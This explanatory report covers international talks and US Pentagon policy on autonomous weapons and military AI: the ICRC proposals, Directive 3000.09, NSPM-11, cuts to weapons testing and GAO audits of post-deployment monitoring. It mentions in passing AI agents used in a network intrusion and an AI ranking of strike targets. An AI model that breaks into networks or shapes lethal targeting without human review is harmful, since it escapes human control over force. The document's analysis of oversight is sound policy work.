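The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, doubts that the existing rules are enough. In 2021 it proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as any that target people. Armies could still use other autonomous weapons, within limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the presence of civilians. Someone would have to supervise these weapons and be able to switch them off in time.

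The ICRC's proposed ban would cover how an army uses a weapon as well as how the weapon is designed. This is sensible, because the same weapon can be predictable in one place and not in another. The ban would presumably allow a warship to use its close-in gun against missiles on an empty sea, but it might not allow this while the ship was moored beside a busy airport.

The proposal doesn't say how much understanding is enough. A strict reading would ban every weapon that uses deep learning to recognise targets, even one that made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, because nobody can fully explain how such a system works. The proposal could also be read loosely enough to permit any weapon that had passed an ordinary acceptance test. A workable treaty would probably have to specify the conditions under which a state must test its weapons and the errors it must report.

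According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), the ICRC has since repeated its argument, contrasting autonomous weapons with a bullet, whose path is distinct and predictable. The contrast is fair for the bullet's flight, but the soldier who fires it can also be unpredictable.

The United States and Russia say that existing law is sufficient and oppose new binding rules. The United States has also argued for years that autonomy can protect civilians by making attacks more precise. If so, a treaty might ban a weapon that would have saved lives. These are serious arguments, but they don't include a way for outsiders to check whether a particular weapon is precise, and each state still judges its own weapons.

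In early September 2026, diplomats in Geneva worked on a draft that would have required autonomous weapons to operate "predictably" and "reliably". American and Russian delegates had both words removed, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which relays a *Washington Post* report. They also had a provision on ethics removed, along with a requirement that a person verify AI-identified targets before a strike. Glavcom, another Ukrainian outlet relaying the *Post*, adds that the removals took about 15 hours on the last day. The two delegations had roughly ten lawyers each, twice as many as others, and proposed changes faster than small delegations could respond.

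The *Post*'s account rests on three people familiar with closed meetings, and neither government's reasons are public. A cautious lawyer might object that "predictably" has no settled legal meaning, so an enemy could accuse a state of breaking the law after any surprise. Still, the American position is awkward, because the US government demands reliability in its own policy. President Trump's order on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but does not list predictability or explanation. It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness covers conditions the system was not meant for.

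The draft went to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, drawing on Reuters, reports that about 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision.

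The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. A group of government experts will spend two years developing an instrument and will recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the compromise a significant achievement. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had voted in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier to negotiate an instrument.

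Those states could write their own treaty, as others did with anti-personnel mines. Richard Lennane, an ICRC adviser quoted by Glavcom, cites mines and chemical weapons as proof that treaties change how armies fight. A predictability requirement would be harder to police than a ban on either weapon. An inspector can count mines in a depot, but would need a weapon's test data and software to check whether it behaves predictably. The owner could also install different software the next day.

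### What the Pentagon requires of its own weapons

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot, and the government has called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ from one weapon to another.

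The directive is more specific about testing, and requires testers to establish that an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or stop or ask for further instructions. If its behaviour could have changed, for example because of machine learning, testers must evaluate it again. Its displays must make sense to trained operators.

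These are the right things to test. Testing a recogniser against an adaptive enemy, for example, would expose it to camouflage chosen to fool it. But the directive requires only that a weapon be robust enough to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures", and sets no maximum failure rate. An official could accept either 60 or 300,000 trials without a failure as adequate, though 300,000 would support a claim of a much lower failure rate.

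Senior officials must also approve certain autonomous weapons twice, before development and before use. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need, but a recent law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress of any waiver. The directive does not cover cyber tools or software that isn't part of a weapon. It therefore exempts agents that break into computer networks, the kind that carried out the Hugging Face attack. A chatbot that helps write intelligence reports is also exempt, and Maven's target recommendations probably are too.

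NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dates the order to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version by late November. It may have missed the deadline or issued the update without announcing it. It has to notify Congress of changes within 30 days but doesn't have to tell anyone else.

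The military had already revised another important document, its doctrine on choosing targets, in April 2026 without announcing the change. Bloomberg discovered the revision, as NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports. The new text describes a future shift from systems in which people initiate actions to systems in which AI initiates them and people monitor it. It says the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not choose or strike targets on its own. The official was describing the present, so this doesn't contradict what the doctrine says about the future.

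### The argument that delay is the greater risk

In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a strategy to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Hegseth explained the strategy in a speech that month, saying military AI would be a race in which the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. He also said it was unacceptable for staffing and committee cycles to take months and years.

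Delay can certainly kill people. Suppose an army wants to test a new weapon for t months before using it. In each month there is a chance r of an attack in which the weapon would have saved D lives. Let q be the chance that testing reveals and removes a fault that would otherwise have killed H people. Counting only lives, the tests are worth the wait if

$$qH > rtD$$

Suppose a base faces a 2 per cent chance each month of a drone attack that would kill ten people, and its new counter-drone gun needs three months of tests. Waiting for the tests would lead to 0.6 deaths on average. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the tests would prevent the gun from shooting down a helicopter with four people on board, they would prevent 0.4 deaths on average, and the army should use the gun now. At 20 per cent, they would prevent 0.8 deaths, and the army should wait.

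Hegseth's claim may therefore hold for some weapons, but it can't hold for all of them. Whether it holds depends on q, which planners can estimate only from the test records of similar systems. The answer will differ between a gun that defends a remote base and a planning tool that could mislead a whole command.

A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September applies his argument to counter-drone systems. Officials must treat delay as an operational risk, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Lawyers should generally finish reviewing a weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Non-weapon systems, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth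 issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued the "corrected copy" in November.

Parts of the memo are reasonable. It stops the services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use, unless something has changed that creates a new risk. It also leaves the law and the rules on using the weapons unchanged. But an official who refuses a request has to sign an explanation and send it to a task force set up to counter drones. If an official doesn't act within 30 days, whoever made the request must notify Hegseth's office. These rules make it easier to approve an uncertain case than to refuse it. Ten days is enough time to read test results, but not to order new tests if the first ones left out bad weather.

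Speed and testing need not conflict as much as Hegseth implies. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, compared Pentagon policy with the practices of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. Those companies involve testers from the start, test repeatedly, use detailed computer models of the product and keep asking users for feedback. The Pentagon's policies for its largest categories of weapons spending mostly did not require these practices. GAO made 13 recommendations, and the Pentagon and the services fully accepted seven. All 13 were still open in March 2026, and some of the promised changes were not due until 2027 or 2028.

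### Cuts at the test office

In 1983, Congress created a separate office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to oversee how the services test their weapons in realistic conditions and to report the results to lawmakers. Its director also belongs to the working group that advises on reviews under Directive 3000.09.

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and drop work that the law didn't require. He expected to save $300 million a year. The office's civilian workforce fell from 126 posts, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. The office also removed 90 of the 173 weapons programmes on its oversight list.

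On those figures, the office had about 1.6 programmes for each civilian employee before the cuts and about 2.8 afterwards, assuming that it filled all 30 posts and added no programmes. The workload per person therefore grew by about 70 per cent, even though the list had shrunk by half. Some removals were harmless because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged the programmes. In other cases, the office decided that oversight was no longer necessary, and whether that was safe depends on who made the decision and how much they knew.

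GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) found that the cuts had reduced the depth and breadth of oversight. The officers who assess individual programmes told GAO that they now had more programmes to cover, sometimes in fields they didn't know. They thought troops were now more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract.

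These officers had just lost most of their colleagues, so they may have been inclined to see danger. GAO didn't identify any case in which the cuts led to a weapon reaching troops with a hidden fault. That isn't surprising after only about a year, since a fault that nobody documented is discovered only when something goes wrong.

### Who watches a system after deployment?

Another GAO report, published on 14 October 2026, examined whether the Pentagon follows its own principles for responsible AI. A 2021 memo sets out six, including testing and real-time monitoring, but they are not binding. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the department had signaled that the memo should be implemented.

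GAO surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The projects included tools that identify targets automatically, process surveillance and help with tactical decisions. Three of the ten officials said they didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the principles. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.

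Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department. Even if GAO had chosen them at random, the true share of officials who didn't know about monitoring could be anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent. Some projects were also at an early stage, so their officials may not have had an answer to give yet. The six officials who reported risks are, if anything, more reassuring than the others, because a team that has found no risks in a target recogniser probably hasn't looked hard for them.

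The answers about monitoring still matter, because some faults will appear only in use. A project has to arrange in advance to save the system's inputs and assign someone to check them. Investigators trying to learn whether Claude's ranking affected the choice of the Minab site would need such records.

The office that is supposed to help projects follow the principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation. Military Times reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan remained incomplete in April 2026, almost four years after the department adopted the plan. A council meant to coordinate the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon agreed to write the council a charter and deal with the staffing, but it had done neither by 22 October.

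Some of these problems are older than Hegseth's tenure, so his preference for speed can't be the whole explanation. The DoD Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that two basic documents on responsibility for AI were still drafts in June 2024, under the Biden administration. These American failings are public because auditors can count posts and publish the result, so Britain's silence about its weapon reviews is not evidence that they go better.

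NSPM-11 orders some new checks. It gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security, and it also calls for plans for an AI test range and a training course on what AI can and can't do. It leaves commanders and agency heads accountable for how they use AI. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that this places accountability inside the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators. A commander can reasonably answer for his choice to use a system, but he depends on testers to tell him how often it fails.

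Congress may tighten the rules. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Another section of the bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget and authority to run operational tests (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). Hegseth wants a similar command by October 2027. Testers in such a command would know the weapons well and could work quickly, but they would report to a commander whose success depended on getting those weapons into service.
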